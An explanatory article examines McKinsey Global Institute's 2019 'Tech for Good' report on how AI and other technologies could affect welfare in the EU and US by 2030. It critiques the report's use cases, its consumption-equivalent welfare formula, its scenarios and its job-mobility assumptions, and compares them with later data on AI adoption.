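# McKinsey Global Institute's 2019 "Tech for Good" report on technology, well-being and disruption

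## What the report is and what evidence it gathered

The McKinsey Global Institute's *Tech for Good* is a May 2019 discussion paper on how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies could affect people's lives in the European Union and the United States by 2030. The institute (MGI) is the research arm of the management consulting firm McKinsey & Company. Seven people wrote the paper: Jacques Bughin, Eric Hazan, Tera Allas, Klemens Hjartar, James Manyika, Pal Erik Sjatil and Irina Shigina. MGI writes for leaders in business and government, and much of the paper is advice to them.

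By 2019 economists had argued at length about how many jobs automation would destroy and how much output it would add. In "Tech for Good", Bughin and colleagues asked more broadly whether people would be better off, counting their health, free time and fear of losing work as well as their income, and what separates a good outcome from a bad one. They concluded that the gains are largest where firms use technology to create new products, rather than mainly to cut labor costs, and where workers get real help in moving between jobs.

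The paper extends a September 2018 MGI simulation of AI's effect on the world economy, which put the gain at about $13 trillion by 2030, or roughly 1.2 percent of extra growth a year. That figure measures only output. If automation costs a warehouse worker $30,000 in wages and adds $30,000 to the owner's profits, total output stays the same even though the worker's life has changed. The 2019 paper covers only the United States and the 28 countries then in the EU, but it counts more of technology's effects on the people living there.

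### GDP, well-being and welfare

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Two countries with the same GDP per person can differ a good deal in how long their people live and how many hours they work. MGI points to several earlier attempts to measure what GDP omits, including the United Nations' Human Development Index, the Better Life Index of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and the report of the Stiglitz Commission, a panel of economists that the French government set up in 2008.

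Well-being is the broadest of the three terms. It covers how well people's lives go, including things that nobody has managed to price. Bughin and colleagues break it into ten factors and study six of them closely:

- job security
- material living standards
- health
- education
- environmental sustainability
- equal opportunities

MGI chose these six because they come up most often in discussions of technology adoption. They don't include safety or trust, although the opinion surveys MGI reviews show that people worry about both, as well as about jobs and living standards. The same surveys show that people are fairly hopeful about the long run, above all about health. MGI acknowledges the dangers of surveillance, fraud and unethical uses of AI, but doesn't study them as closely as jobs and health.

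MGI uses "welfare" to mean the part of well-being that its team could express in money. The measure starts from GDP and adjusts for health, longevity, leisure, inequality and the risk of unemployment. It only partly overlaps with the six themes. Education, the environment and equal opportunities have no separate terms and count only to the extent that they change something else, such as output. Leisure has a term but is not one of the six themes. Much of the evidence MGI collected therefore concerns benefits that its headline welfare estimates leave out.

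### Technology as a remedy for its own disruption

MGI argues that the technologies that disrupt work can also help displaced workers, who are usually thought to depend on state benefits and training. Online platforms can teach new skills and match job seekers to vacancies faster than older methods, which shortens the time between jobs. Remote-working tools let people take jobs far from home. Automation also lowers some prices, so a reduced income buys more. Clothing prices, for example, fell by about 10 percent in real terms after 1998, by MGI's figures. MGI puts most weight on a slower mechanism, in which new products that customers want raise the overall demand for labor and so provide jobs for displaced workers.

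The argument relies heavily on job security because of research on life satisfaction. MGI notes that having a job does not make people much more satisfied, but losing one does them large and lasting harm, especially when they also lose income. Shortening a person's unemployment by two months is therefore worth more to them than two months' pay.

Job-matching platforms are still a limited remedy. MGI admits that the loss of income after displacement would hurt people in a way that job platforms or other technologies "could not rapidly offset". This concession is more important than its place in the paper suggests. A platform can help displaced workers find their next job sooner, but until they are paid again, they need savings, a partner's earnings or public support to cover expenses such as rent. MGI's simulations leave out major policies such as wage support.

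### The library of use cases

To show that the remedy exists, the team built a library of about 600 use cases. A use case is one specific application of a technology, such as software that grades exam papers. MGI took its cases from industry sources, experts, academic literature and its own previous work, and the team also searched the press. It looked only at technologies that were already spreading or beginning to spread, and sorted them into eight groups:

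- data and AI
- connectivity and platforms, which include the mobile internet and the cloud
- robotics, including autonomous vehicles
- the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with sensors and a network connection
- virtual and augmented reality
- digital fabrication, such as 3-D printing
- new materials and biotechnology
- clean technology, mainly renewable energy

The team then mapped the technologies to the six themes. Data and AI feature in more than 60 percent of the cases, connectivity and platforms in 35 percent, and robotics in 16 percent. These three shares add up to more than 100 percent because one case can use several technologies. A telemedicine service, for example, may need both a mobile connection and diagnostic software.

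MGI's 60 percent share for AI also includes "advanced analytics", which covers a good deal of statistical forecasting that many people would not call AI. In one of MGI's health examples, staff at a public hospital in Rio de Janeiro used analytics to shorten intensive care stays by three days. That may be an excellent use of data, but it is little evidence about AI itself.

Job matching is the use case closest to the paper's central claim. A matching system compares a person's skills and experience with a large number of vacancies and suggests the likeliest fits, including some the person would never have found. Bughin and colleagues estimate that this cuts search times by 40 to 50 percent. For example, if someone who earned $800 a week would otherwise need 20 weeks to find work, the system would shorten the search to 10 to 12 weeks and reduce the lost pay from $16,000 to between $8,000 and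 $9,600. This calculation assumes that the new job pays as well as the old one, which faster matching does not guarantee. MGI estimates that employers also save up to 7 percent on recruiting, training, onboarding and staff turnover.

In a second case, Partners Healthcare, a hospital group in Boston, gave home monitoring devices to 3,000 patients with congestive heart failure and tracked their weight, blood pressure and other signs. MGI reports that hospital readmissions among these patients fell by 44 percent and that the program saved more than $10 million over six years, or a little over $550 per patient per year. The mechanism is plausible, since a sudden gain in weight can be a sign of fluid build-up before the patient feels ill. It is harder to know how much of the drop the devices caused. That depends on how similar patients fared without them, and on how much was due to the staff who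 read the measurements and acted on them.

The evidence is weaker in a third case, on equal opportunities. Textio, a startup, uses machine learning to find wording in job advertisements that appeals more to men than to women. MGI reports that one of its clients, the telecoms company Vodafone, had a 7 percent rise in female recruits after it began to scan and rephrase its advertisements. The rise may have had other causes, because a company that buys such software has probably decided to hire more women and may be taking several other steps to do so.

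All three figures describe effects on the people or the organization using the tool. Bughin and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded only these first-order effects and left out whatever follows from them. The omission hardly matters for some uses, since keeping one heart patient out of hospital does not put another in. It could matter a great deal in job matching. If the number of vacancies is fixed, the person who finds work eight weeks sooner may simply have taken a job that someone else would have got, and that other person now waits longer. The saving of 40 to 50 percent would then be much smaller for job seekers as a group than for each user. Traffic management raises a similar doubt. MGI estimates that AI-based control of traffic lights and flows can reduce the harm to health from air pollution by 3 to 15 percent, but roads that flow more freely also tend to attract more cars.

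The cases are also unevenly spread. In an appendix table that counts them by technology and theme, Bughin and colleagues list 100 data and AI cases for health and only 31 for job security. The lower number understates what MGI found on jobs, since much of the help it describes there comes from platforms rather than from data and AI. The gap is still awkward for a paper about smoothing disruption, because that disruption is mostly the loss of work, and AI could do a lot for health even if it displaced no workers.

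The case counts do not measure where technology does the most good, and Bughin and colleagues warn that the library cannot rank technologies. The counts reflect how many examples the team came across, which depends on what companies publicize and what journalists cover. One vaccine platform could do more good than fifty fitness apps and would still count once. Press searches also favor successes, because a hospital is more likely to issue a press release about saving $10 million than about a failed pilot. MGI describes the collection as not exhaustive, and it does report some disappointments, such as heavy spending on school computers that has not always improved pupils' results.

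Some of the report's supporting numbers are MGI's own projections. MGI estimates that telemedicine could replace up to half of in-person outpatient consultations in India by 2025, saving $4 billion to $5 billion a year, and that online talent platforms could help as many as 60 million people find more suitable work by then. The report presents these projections alongside historical data, such as the spread of the mobile-money service M-Pesa to 40 percent of Kenyan adults within three years of its launch in 2007. Kenya and India are also outside the area that MGI later modeled, and a payment service that reaches people who have never had a bank account does less in countries where most adults already have one.

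The library is good evidence that helpful uses exist in all six themes and that some have worked in at least one place. It cannot show how often such tools succeed or how large their effect would be across a whole economy.

### Funding, advisers and the French summits

The paper draws on earlier McKinsey work, and MGI says that McKinsey's partners fund its research and that nobody commissioned the paper. It also names outside advisers. Richard Layard is an economist known for research on happiness. Christopher Pissarides shared the 2010 Nobel prize in economics for work on how workers are matched with job vacancies, and Diane Coyle has written widely on what GDP measures and misses. Their expertise closely matches the paper's subject, but the estimates are MGI's own.

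McKinsey sells advice on adopting technology. The firm's profile page *Eric Hazan* describes one of the report's seven authors as a senior partner in Paris who focuses on digital transformation and spends considerable time advising investment funds and governments on digital issues. *L'influence des cabinets de conseil sur les politiques publiques*, a report by a French Senate committee of inquiry, names McKinsey among the private firms that advise the state day to day on its strategy, organization and computer systems. McKinsey therefore stands to earn money if executives and ministers accept that technology brings benefits when its adoption is managed well. This doesn't make MGI's numbers wrong, but it is a reason to want outside confirmation of any figure that rests on McKinsey's own earlier work.

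The firm's connection with France is also relevant to the choice of themes. In a footnote, Bughin and colleagues link most of the six themes to the "Tech4Good" summits, meetings of technology executives and other leaders that the French Presidency began in 2018. Édouard Philippe, then prime minister, closed the first summit on 23 May 2018. In his speech, *Discours de M. Édouard Philippe, Premier ministre* (2018), he told the guests that progress which benefits a few at the expense of the many hardly deserves to be called progress, and that skills were the number one issue. He did not mention McKinsey.

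The French Presidency's *Tech for Good Summit Progress report* (2020) describes the firm's role. According to its foreword, the participating companies made their commitments at the 2019 summit with the "methodological, strategic, and knowledge support of McKinsey teams". The French Presidency thanks Hazan for leading the project that year and in the three years before, lists Sjatil among the participants, and credits Manyika with expertise on the future of work. By 2020 the summit had working groups on education, the future of work, diversity, economic inclusiveness and the environment, which correspond closely to all of MGI's six themes except health. The groups on inclusiveness and the environment were recent additions, so the summit may have drawn on MGI's ideas as well as MGI on the summit's. All this is compatible with MGI's statement that nobody commissioned the paper, but the paper's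 themes came partly from an event that one of its authors was helping to run.

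## How the report puts a value on well-being

MGI needed a common unit to weigh a longer life against a lost job. It borrowed the consumption equivalent from *Beyond GDP?*, a 2016 article in the *American Economic Review* by the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow. A consumption equivalent is the change in a person's consumption that would matter to them as much as a given change in health, leisure or risk. If you would give up 2 percent of your spending in every year of your life for access to a new medical treatment, the treatment is worth 2 percent of your consumption to you, regardless of its price.

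Jones and Klenow built the measure to compare countries. They imagine someone about to live a whole life in a country without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, or how long they will live. They then work out what share of American consumption would leave that person as well off in the United States as in the other country. In their data, French income per head was about 67 percent of the American level, but French welfare was about 92 percent, because the French lived longer, worked fewer hours and had more equal consumption. MGI instead compared one region at two dates and tried to isolate the part of the change in welfare that technology causes.

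### The formula

In its simplest form, which ignores discounting and growth over a lifetime, a person's expected lifetime utility is:

U = e × [ū + log c + v(ℓ) − ½σ²]

- e is life expectancy in years.
- c is average consumption per person, and log is the natural logarithm.
- ℓ is the share of waking hours that a person does not spend at work, and v(ℓ) is the value of that time.
- σ² is the variance of log consumption across people, a measure of inequality.
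- ū is a constant that stands for the value of being alive, over and above consumption and leisure.

The bracket is the value of one average year, and multiplying it by e gives the value of a lifetime. Now let λ be the factor by which consumption in situation 1 would have to rise to make it as good as situation 2. Setting the two lifetimes equal and solving for λ gives:

log λ = [(e₂ − e₁) / e₁] × [ū + log c₂ + v(ℓ₂) − ½σ₂²] + (log c₂ − log c₁) + [v(ℓ₂) − v(ℓ₁)] − ½(σ₂² − σ₁²)

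For small changes log λ is nearly a percentage, so a result of 0.02 means 2 percent of consumption.

Inequality lowers the total because of the logarithm. An extra $1,000 does more for someone who lives on $20,000 than for someone who lives on $60,000. Under this formula, an even chance of either income, which averages $40,000, is worth only as much as a guaranteed $34,600. The last term of the equation extends this to a whole population. If the variance of log consumption rises from 0.30 to 0.34, the total falls by half the change, or 0.02. For someone who spends $40,000 a year, that is as bad as losing $800 a year.

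The value of a longer life depends on ū, which nobody can observe directly. Jones and Klenow set it so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth about $6 million, in line with research on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Their *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"* (2016) puts the result at $5.86 million, or about 170 years of average consumption. Since a 40-year-old American has roughly 40 years left, each year of life is worth a little over four years of consumption, or about $147,000.

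Suppose life expectancy rises from 80 years to 80.4, an increase of 0.5 percent. Multiplying that by 4.25 gives 2.1 percent of consumption, so five extra months of life are worth about $850 a year to someone who spends $40,000. Small changes in longevity can easily outweigh large changes in the economy under this method, because Jones and Klenow place a high value on being alive at all.

More leisure raises the total through v(ℓ), though people who cut their working hours usually consume less too. Jones and Klenow count 16 waking hours a day, or 5,840 a year, and treat every waking hour outside work as leisure. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year therefore has 69 percent of their waking hours as leisure.

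### What MGI added

That definition of leisure is a problem for a study of automation. If the same person loses their job, their leisure rises from 69 to 100 percent, and the formula counts the increase as a gain. In a column for the economics site VoxEU, MGI's authors call unemployment "forced leisure" and treat it separately from leisure that people choose. They expect chosen leisure to come mostly from home automation. Counting the time this saves requires another change to the definition, because Jones and Klenow already include housework in leisure, so a robot that saves someone an hour of vacuuming would not change ℓ.

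MGI also added a term for health apart from longevity. Under the original formula, a year in constant pain is worth as much as a year in good health. Jones and Klenow acknowledge this in their appendix, explaining that they followed a long tradition of measuring the quantity of life because it is easier to measure than the quality. MGI's term should capture benefits such as fewer hospital stays for heart patients, but it can lead to double counting. A telemedicine subscription adds to GDP when a patient pays for it, and the health term counts the benefit again if the patient's health improves, even though better health was the reason for paying. Jones and Klenow mention a similar risk in their own measure, which includes medical spending in consumption.

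MGI values the effect of work stress separately. New technology can take over tedious or dangerous tasks, but it can also speed up work and leave people unsure whether they will keep their jobs. On balance, MGI expects a small loss of well-being from these effects in its average scenario, the baseline projection for 2017 to 2030.

Fear of unemployment lowers the well-being even of people who never lose their jobs. "Tech for Good" accounts for this with expected utility, in which a risk-averse person dislikes a gamble more than its average result would suggest. A worker with a 5 percent chance of losing half their consumption has an average loss of 2.5 percent. Under the report's logarithmic formula, however, they would give up about 3.4 percent of their consumption to remove the risk, and the difference of almost 1 percent is due to uncertainty alone. This understates the harm if, as research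 on life satisfaction suggests, losing a job hurts people by more than the lost income.

Finally, MGI subtracts an amount for the lower share of income that people consume. Automation can move some income from wages to profits, and owners of capital save more of their income than workers do, so GDP may grow faster than household consumption.

Unemployment affects nearly all of these components. When automation displaces a worker who takes a year to find another job, the economy loses a year of that person's output, incomes become less equal, the worker has leisure they did not want, their health may suffer, and their colleagues start to worry. The assumption about how quickly people find new work therefore affects most of the total. If MGI's assumption is too optimistic, the resulting errors will all go in the same direction.

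It also makes the terms hard to separate. In Jones and Klenow's thought experiment, inequality is a risk because a person who doesn't know their place in society might turn out to be poor, and unemployment is one way to be poor. If the same layoffs widen the spread of consumption and also count as unemployment risk, part of the damage is counted twice and MGI's total is too low. The type of inequality is also a problem, because the formula calls for inequality of consumption, whereas MGI's VoxEU article refers to inequality of income. Income is usually more unequal than consumption, since people draw on savings, benefits and family when their earnings fall.

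### The average scenario

MGI breaks down the average scenario as follows, in percentage points of welfare growth per person per year:

| Component | Contribution |
|---|---|
| GDP | +1.0 |
| Longevity | +0.4 |
| Health apart from longevity | +0.2 |
| Leisure | +0.1 |
| Work stress | −0.1 |
| Inequality | −0.3 |
| Lower share of income consumed | −0.1 |
| Unemployment risk | −0.2 |
| **Total** | **+1.0** |

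The VoxEU column gives 1.1 for the same projection. It notes that growth rates for GDP and non-GDP welfare do not add up exactly, so a gap of 0.1 matters little.

The 1.0 figure is technology's contribution to welfare growth, not a forecast of total welfare growth. Welfare also grows for reasons that have little to do with new technology, such as better schooling or less smoking. VoxEU puts technology's share of past welfare growth in the United States and Europe at roughly one-third, which implies total growth of about 3 percent a year. For someone who spends $40,000 a year, a contribution of 1 percent a year from 2017 to 2030 would be worth as much as an extra $5,500 of annual spending by 2030.

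The average scenario's total of 1.0 points a year is close to past estimates. MGI estimates that technology added 1.1 points a year to welfare between 1980 and 2007 and 0.8 points between 2007 and 2014, the years of the financial crisis and the slow recovery. In the past, about 0.6 points came through GDP and 0.4 from everything else, according to the figures in VoxEU. In the average scenario, however, the whole 1.0 comes through GDP, because losses of 0.7 points outside GDP cancel out equal gains.

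The average scenario matches the past only because MGI expects technology to add far more to GDP than it used to. MGI bases this on its own earlier simulation of AI. If technology kept adding 0.6 points to GDP and nothing else in the table changed, the total would also be 0.6, which is lower than in the years after the crisis. That figure is probably too low, since slower adoption would displace fewer workers and so reduce the losses too. Still, people who doubt the growth forecast will find very little other net gain in the average scenario.

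The formula also allows some of the entries to be converted roughly into changes in life expectancy and inequality. With Jones and Klenow's value of life, 0.4 points a year for longevity corresponds to about 27 extra days of life expectancy each year, or close to one additional year by 2030, which is a lot to credit to technology alone. A loss of 0.3 points a year from inequality implies that the variance of log consumption rises by 0.006 a year, or by nearly 0.08 over the whole period. If the variance started at 0.30, it would rise by about a quarter.

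These conversions use Jones and Klenow's numbers because MGI does not appear to give its own utility function or the value it chose for a year of life. Bughin and colleagues cite values from $50,000 to $200,000. If MGI used about $147,000, the value Jones and Klenow's calibration implies, then switching to $50,000 would lower the longevity gain from 0.4 points to a little over 0.1, and switching to $200,000 would raise it to more than 0.5. Depending on this choice alone, the total would range from about 0.7 to 1.1, and the range would be wider if the health term uses the same value.

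A single dollar value would also be a problem in a study of 29 countries, because the dollar value of life varies with local consumption. In Jones and Klenow's appendix, the remaining life of a 40-year-old is worth $5.86 million in the United States, $3.63 million in France and $2.79 million in Spain. Measured in years of each country's own consumption, the American and French figures are almost the same and the Spanish one is only about 8 percent lower. A researcher who applies the American dollar value everywhere, instead of scaling it to local consumption, will make longevity look much more important in the poorer countries.

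### Measuring a transition with a snapshot

Jones and Klenow, who devised the method, raise the most serious objection to it. In their appendix, they write that their index uses data from one country in one year, much as life expectancy summarizes the death rates of a single year. It assumes that consumption grows at the same rate at every age and that leisure and mortality at each age stay fixed. For this reason, they write, it is "not good at capturing transition dynamics". When consumption, leisure or life expectancy is in transition or breaks with its trend, as in China after 1978, a person's actual lifetime utility could differ markedly from the index's estimate. They add that the problem is worse if people's satisfaction in one year depends on what happened to them in earlier years.

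MGI's report is about a transition. Two economies could reach the same income, life expectancy and inequality in 2030 even if a million workers in one of them had spent three years unemployed before then. A snapshot of 2030 would miss this difference. An average over the whole period is better, but it still spreads the harm across everyone, when a 55-year-old machinist may bear a great deal of it and never recover.

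The error can also make technology look less beneficial than it is. Jones and Klenow point out that when a country is moving toward a higher level of consumption, its current consumption understates how well off people will be over their lifetimes. If firms invest their extra profits in equipment that raises output later, households get some of that consumption back after 2030, and MGI's deduction of 0.1 for the lower share of income consumed is too large. Jones and Klenow found that differences in the share consumed are lasting for most countries, so the problem did little harm to their comparisons. MGI can't assume this as easily, because the share changes in its projection.

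MGI partly answers this criticism by including terms for unemployment risk, stress and forced leisure, which are meant to capture transition costs the formula would otherwise miss. It writes in VoxEU that small frictions in the labor market can sharply raise unemployment, and that ordinary people cannot wait out such risks over a long period. It presents the numbers as a simulation whose results depend on how well countries manage the change, with welfare growth of 1.5 to 2.0 percent a year in the best scenario. These qualifications are fair, but they don't fix the method. Jones and Klenow suggest starting instead from an economy's stocks of skills, capital and know-how, and from how well people can keep up their spending when their income falls. The latter is close to what a displaced worker needs to know.

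Like Jones and Klenow, MGI evaluates welfare for a representative citizen. It therefore uses one set of preferences for everyone, even though a young programmer and an older clerk may feel very differently about the risk of having to change careers.

### What the measure leaves out

Jones and Klenow acknowledge that they left out the natural environment, although clean air and water improve life now and help sustain consumption later. MGI's welfare estimate also omits the environment, as well as trust and ties with friends and neighbors. Omitting trust is a little odd, because the VoxEU column opens with the worry that fear of technology is making people mistrust institutions and turn to populism.

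The United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), written by an independent expert group, covers most of these gaps. The Secretary-General appointed the group in 2025 to recommend measures to complement GDP. Richard Layard and Diane Coyle, who advised MGI, were among the many people who helped it. The group proposes 31 indicators, including environmental quality, social cohesion, the quality of institutions and people's own reports of how their lives are going. It also argues that judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone would be "myopic", since AI could speed up productivity growth and cause mass unemployment at the same time.

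The valuation also leaves out the benefits of free digital services, which would count in technology's favor. GDP counts what people pay, so a free map or chatbot adds little to it directly, however useful people find it. None of the six channels listed in MGI's VoxEU article covers this benefit. Economists call it consumer surplus, the gap between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it.

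The Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2025) presented GDP-B, a way to include it that he developed with four co-authors. The researchers offer people money to give up a service and see who accepts. Some participants risk actually losing the service, so they have a reason to answer honestly. The researchers use the answers to estimate the price at which nobody would want the service, and they treat its introduction as a fall from that price to zero. They can then estimate how much the new service adds to welfare and set a lower bound on how much it adds to real growth.

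*What is Generative AI Worth?*, a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, uses the same kind of experiment to estimate how much American adults would need to be paid to give up AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Over the same period, the number of adult users grew from 98 million to 115 million, and the total surplus rose from $116 billion to $172 billion a year. The lab's guide to the method, also titled *What is generative AI worth?*, explains that people who give up a paid service also save the subscription fee, so their answers already allow for its price.

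An increase of $56 billion is close to 0.2 percent of American GDP, about as large as MGI's whole deduction for unemployment risk. But the median user valued the tools at $11.40 a month in 2026, much less than the average. If every user valued them at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. A small group of people who value AI very highly accounts for most of the surplus. It would matter who they are, because Jones and Klenow's formula gives less weight to gains that go mainly to people who are already well off. Some of the surplus may also overlap with benefits that MGI does include, such as time saved at home.

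The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's GDP, has tried a more cautious approach. *The Progression of "Free" Digital Content to AI* (2026), one of its working papers, treats free content as a barter in which people receive something useful in exchange for exposure to advertising and marketing. Counting this content adds 0.09 percentage points a year to American GDP growth between 1995 and 2022, and 0.22 points between 2022 and 2025. BEA's *Research Spotlight* identifies AI as the likely cause of the recent jump and finds that the adjustment makes the recent growth slowdown smaller but does not reverse it. It also values the content that users created in 2025 at $407 billion, compared with $1,489 billion for free content from firms.

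If similar amounts applied to Europe, they would raise MGI's average scenario by perhaps 0.1 or 0.2 points a year. The BEA figure can't simply be added, because it also covers older media such as television, but the adjustment would fairly clearly be upward. The UN group's additions could lower the scenario, but the amount is unknown because the group has not converted its indicators into money or combined them into one total. It recommends developing a few headline figures later. Until then, a government that sees output rise while trust falls must decide for itself how to weigh one against the other.

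## The scenarios and what drives their results

According to MGI, whether the future turns out better or worse than the average scenario depends on what firms choose to use new technology for and how much governments and employers choose to help the workers it displaces.

Innovation-focused adoption means using technology mainly to create products and markets and to make workers more capable, while cost-focused adoption means using it mainly to cut costs and replace labor. For example, a bank that installs software to read loan applications could dismiss half its loan officers, or it could keep them and start lending to small shops whose applications used to cost too much to assess.

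Transition management is retraining, job matching and other help for workers whose jobs change or disappear. Active governments and employers have this help ready when layoffs begin, while reactive ones wait until unemployment has risen. The two choices give four combinations, and MGI publishes results for three of them, in percentage points of growth per person per year:

| Scenario | Adoption | Transition management | Welfare | GDP |
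|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average scenario | In between | In between | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "Low growth, low welfare" | Cost-focused | Reactive | 0.5–0.8 | 0.6–0.8 |
| "High growth, low welfare" | Innovation-focused | Reactive | 1.2–1.3 | 1.0 |
| "Tech for better lives" | Innovation-focused | Active | 1.5–2.0 | 1.3–1.5 |
| No results | Cost-focused | Active | – | – |

Small differences add up over 13 years, so by 2030 welfare in "Tech for better lives", the best scenario, is roughly 7 to 14 percent higher than in the average scenario. For someone who spends $40,000 a year, the gain by then is worth about $5,500 of extra annual spending in the average scenario, $8,500 to $11,700 in the best, and $2,700 to $4,400 in the worst.

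The name "High growth, low welfare" doesn't fit the scenario's results. GDP grows no faster than in the average scenario, and welfare grows faster than it does in that scenario or did from 1980 to 2007. The label makes sense only relative to the other combinations, because growth is higher than in the worst scenario and welfare is lower than in the best. Someone who read only the labels might conclude that innovation without retraining leaves people badly off, but it is the second-best outcome in MGI's figures.

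At the midpoint of each range, switching from cost-focused to innovation-focused adoption adds 0.6 points a year to welfare and 0.3 to GDP if transition management stays reactive. Active transition management then adds another 0.5 points to welfare and 0.4 to GDP. Helping displaced workers therefore raises output slightly more than innovation does, presumably because people who find work sooner start producing sooner.

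None of the three published scenarios combines cost-focused adoption with good retraining. Many governments are likely to face that combination, because they can pay for retraining but have little control over why firms buy software. The published scenarios are consistent with two different results for it. If active transition management adds 0.5 points whatever firms do, the total would be about 1.15 points, better than the average scenario. If retraining works only when innovative firms are creating jobs to retrain for, the total would stay near 0.65.

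### From new products to jobs and wages

MGI expects innovation to help workers by raising demand. Suppose a firm of 100 people automates a fifth of its work. If sales stay the same, 20 people lose their jobs. If the firm also launches a product that raises sales by 25 percent, it still needs all 100 people. When many firms do this at once, they compete for workers, which pushes up wages and shortens the time displaced people spend looking for a job. Workers then spend their higher wages, raising demand further.

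Cost cutting can have the same effect if it leads to lower prices. If automation lets the firm charge 10 percent less and customers then buy 25 percent more, the firm can keep all its workers. But customers rarely respond that strongly to a cheaper version of something they already buy, which is a reason to put more hope in new products. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that American executives credit their gains from AI mainly to innovation and demand rather than to cost cutting.

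The mechanism is less reliable for a whole economy than for one firm. Some of the money people spend on a new product would otherwise have gone to another firm, whose workers then lose out. Total employment rises only if total spending rises, and that depends on who receives the extra income. MGI's authors expect automation to lower labor's share of income, as they write in their VoxEU column.

In MGI's results, inequality worsens by about the same amount in every scenario, including the best one, which makes the average person better off. This happens even though higher demand for labor should also reduce inequality. The VoxEU column suggests that the reason is that companies adopt technology at different speeds and with different degrees of success, so some pull away from the rest. Innovation may widen that gap even as it helps people at the bottom find work.

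### The job-mobility assumption

Bughin and colleagues model transition management partly through the chance that a displaced worker finds a job in another sector within a year. They set this chance at 70 percent in the average scenario and between 63 and 77 percent across the scenarios.

If 1,000 cashiers have to leave retail, 300 of them are still looking for work after a year in the average scenario, compared with 370 at the low end of the range and 230 at the high end. If a person's chance of finding work stays the same from month to month, the average search lasts about 10 months in the average scenario, 12 at the low end and 8 at the high end. For someone who used to earn $800 a week, the difference between the two ends is about 17 weeks, or $13,500 in lost pay.

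The effect on unemployment also depends on how many people lose their jobs. In the average scenario, if 1 percent of the workforce has to change sector each year, about 0.8 percent will be looking for work at any time. If displacement doubles and mobility falls to the low end, that share rises to 2 percent.

The cashier example is optimistic because it assumes that someone who has searched for a year is as likely to be hired as someone who lost a job last week. Employers are often reluctant to hire people who have been out of work for a long time, so the real wait at the low end would probably be longer.

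MGI's mobility range is cautious compared with its own use cases. MGI estimates that job-matching software cuts search times by 40 to 50 percent, but the best figure in the range implies a search only about 18 percent shorter than average. This caution is sensible, because moving to a new sector usually takes more than a good match.

The narrow range also means that mobility can explain only a small part of the difference between the scenarios. Even if 3 percent of the workforce had to change sector every year, moving from the low end to the high end would put only about 1 percent more of the workforce back in work and raise output by roughly 1 percent. But by 2030, GDP in "Tech for better lives" is 7 to 12 percent higher than in "Low growth, low welfare".

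### What MGI assumed and what it calculated

An appendix table lists the inputs for each scenario, and two of the most important concern health. In "Tech for better lives", longevity improves faster than in the average scenario. Health apart from longevity improves at 50 to 72 percent of the longevity rate, depending on the scenario. MGI chose these numbers, so they do not depend on what firms do or how quickly displaced workers find jobs in the simulation.

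In the average scenario, longevity adds 0.4 points a year to welfare and health adds 0.2, which matches the 50 percent figure. At 72 percent, health would add almost 0.3 points even if the longevity gain stayed at 0.4. If the longevity gain also rose by half, to 0.6 points, health would add more than 0.4. Together they would add just over 1 point a year, compared with 0.6 in the average scenario, not counting any gains from job changes or new products.

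The published totals suggest that these inputs account for much of the best scenario's advantage. "Tech for better lives" beats the average scenario by 0.5 to 1.0 points of welfare a year. Faster GDP growth contributes 0.3 to 0.5 points of that, which leaves 0.2 to 0.5 from everything else. Inequality contributes almost nothing to the difference. Unemployment risk and work stress together subtract 0.3 points in the average scenario, so even if good management removed both, reaching the full 0.5 would also require gains from health and longevity.

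Linking health to innovation is reasonable when firms innovate in health, for example by developing better diagnostic software. In VoxEU, MGI describes its best scenario as one in which firms work on extending healthy lifetimes. But a country whose firms excel at video games and advertising would also count as innovation-focused, and its people might live no longer.

The worst scenario has a similar problem because it combines cost-focused firms with governments that cut their support for research. The VoxEU column's description of the scenario also includes less attention to health and large obstacles to the spread of technology. Each of these three changes would lower welfare even if firms had the best motives. To find out how much the motives matter, MGI would have had to change only the motives and hold research, health and the speed of adoption constant.

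### Whether resisting technology is worse

MGI infers from its scenarios that people would be worse off if they resisted technology. Its numbers support a narrower claim, that the average person would be worse off if society refused all new technology. They measure what technology adds to welfare, which is at least 0.5 points a year for the average person even in the worst scenario, and would be roughly zero without new technology.

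But few people who resist one technology want to stop them all. A drivers' union may ask for a two-year delay to self-driving trucks and not object to software that detects cancer. A selective delay would reduce growth somewhat but could also reduce unemployment risk and stress. MGI did not simulate one. The worst scenario's poor result is little evidence against going slowly, because that scenario combines the slow spread of technology with cost cutting, weak health gains and less research.

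Bughin and colleagues describe the scenarios as "what if" simulations, not forecasts. This is a fair reply to the objection that 2030 will look different, but a less convincing one to the problem with the inputs, because a simulation of what happens if firms focus on innovation should change little besides that focus.

### The assumptions compared with events since 2019

The simulation also depends on assumptions about the technology. MGI assumes that about half of firms will have adopted it by 2030, that machines could do about 45 percent of work hours, and that general AI, meaning a system able to do most kinds of mental work, will not be in wide use by then. It also expects longevity to keep rising steadily.

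Adoption is roughly on course. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. That share would have to grow by about 23 percent a year to reach 50 percent by the end of 2030. It grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025.

Other surveys give very different figures. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5 to 40 percent across 16 surveys. The estimates depend largely on whether a survey counts firms or workers. The trade site TechInformed compares the 18 percent figure with an estimate of 78 percent that weights firms by employment. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but employ only 26.6 percent of workers, and large employers have adopted AI sooner.

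Most of this use is still light. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, found that 69 percent of firms use AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Adoption rates count a firm that has rebuilt its business around AI the same as one where somebody uses it to draft emails.

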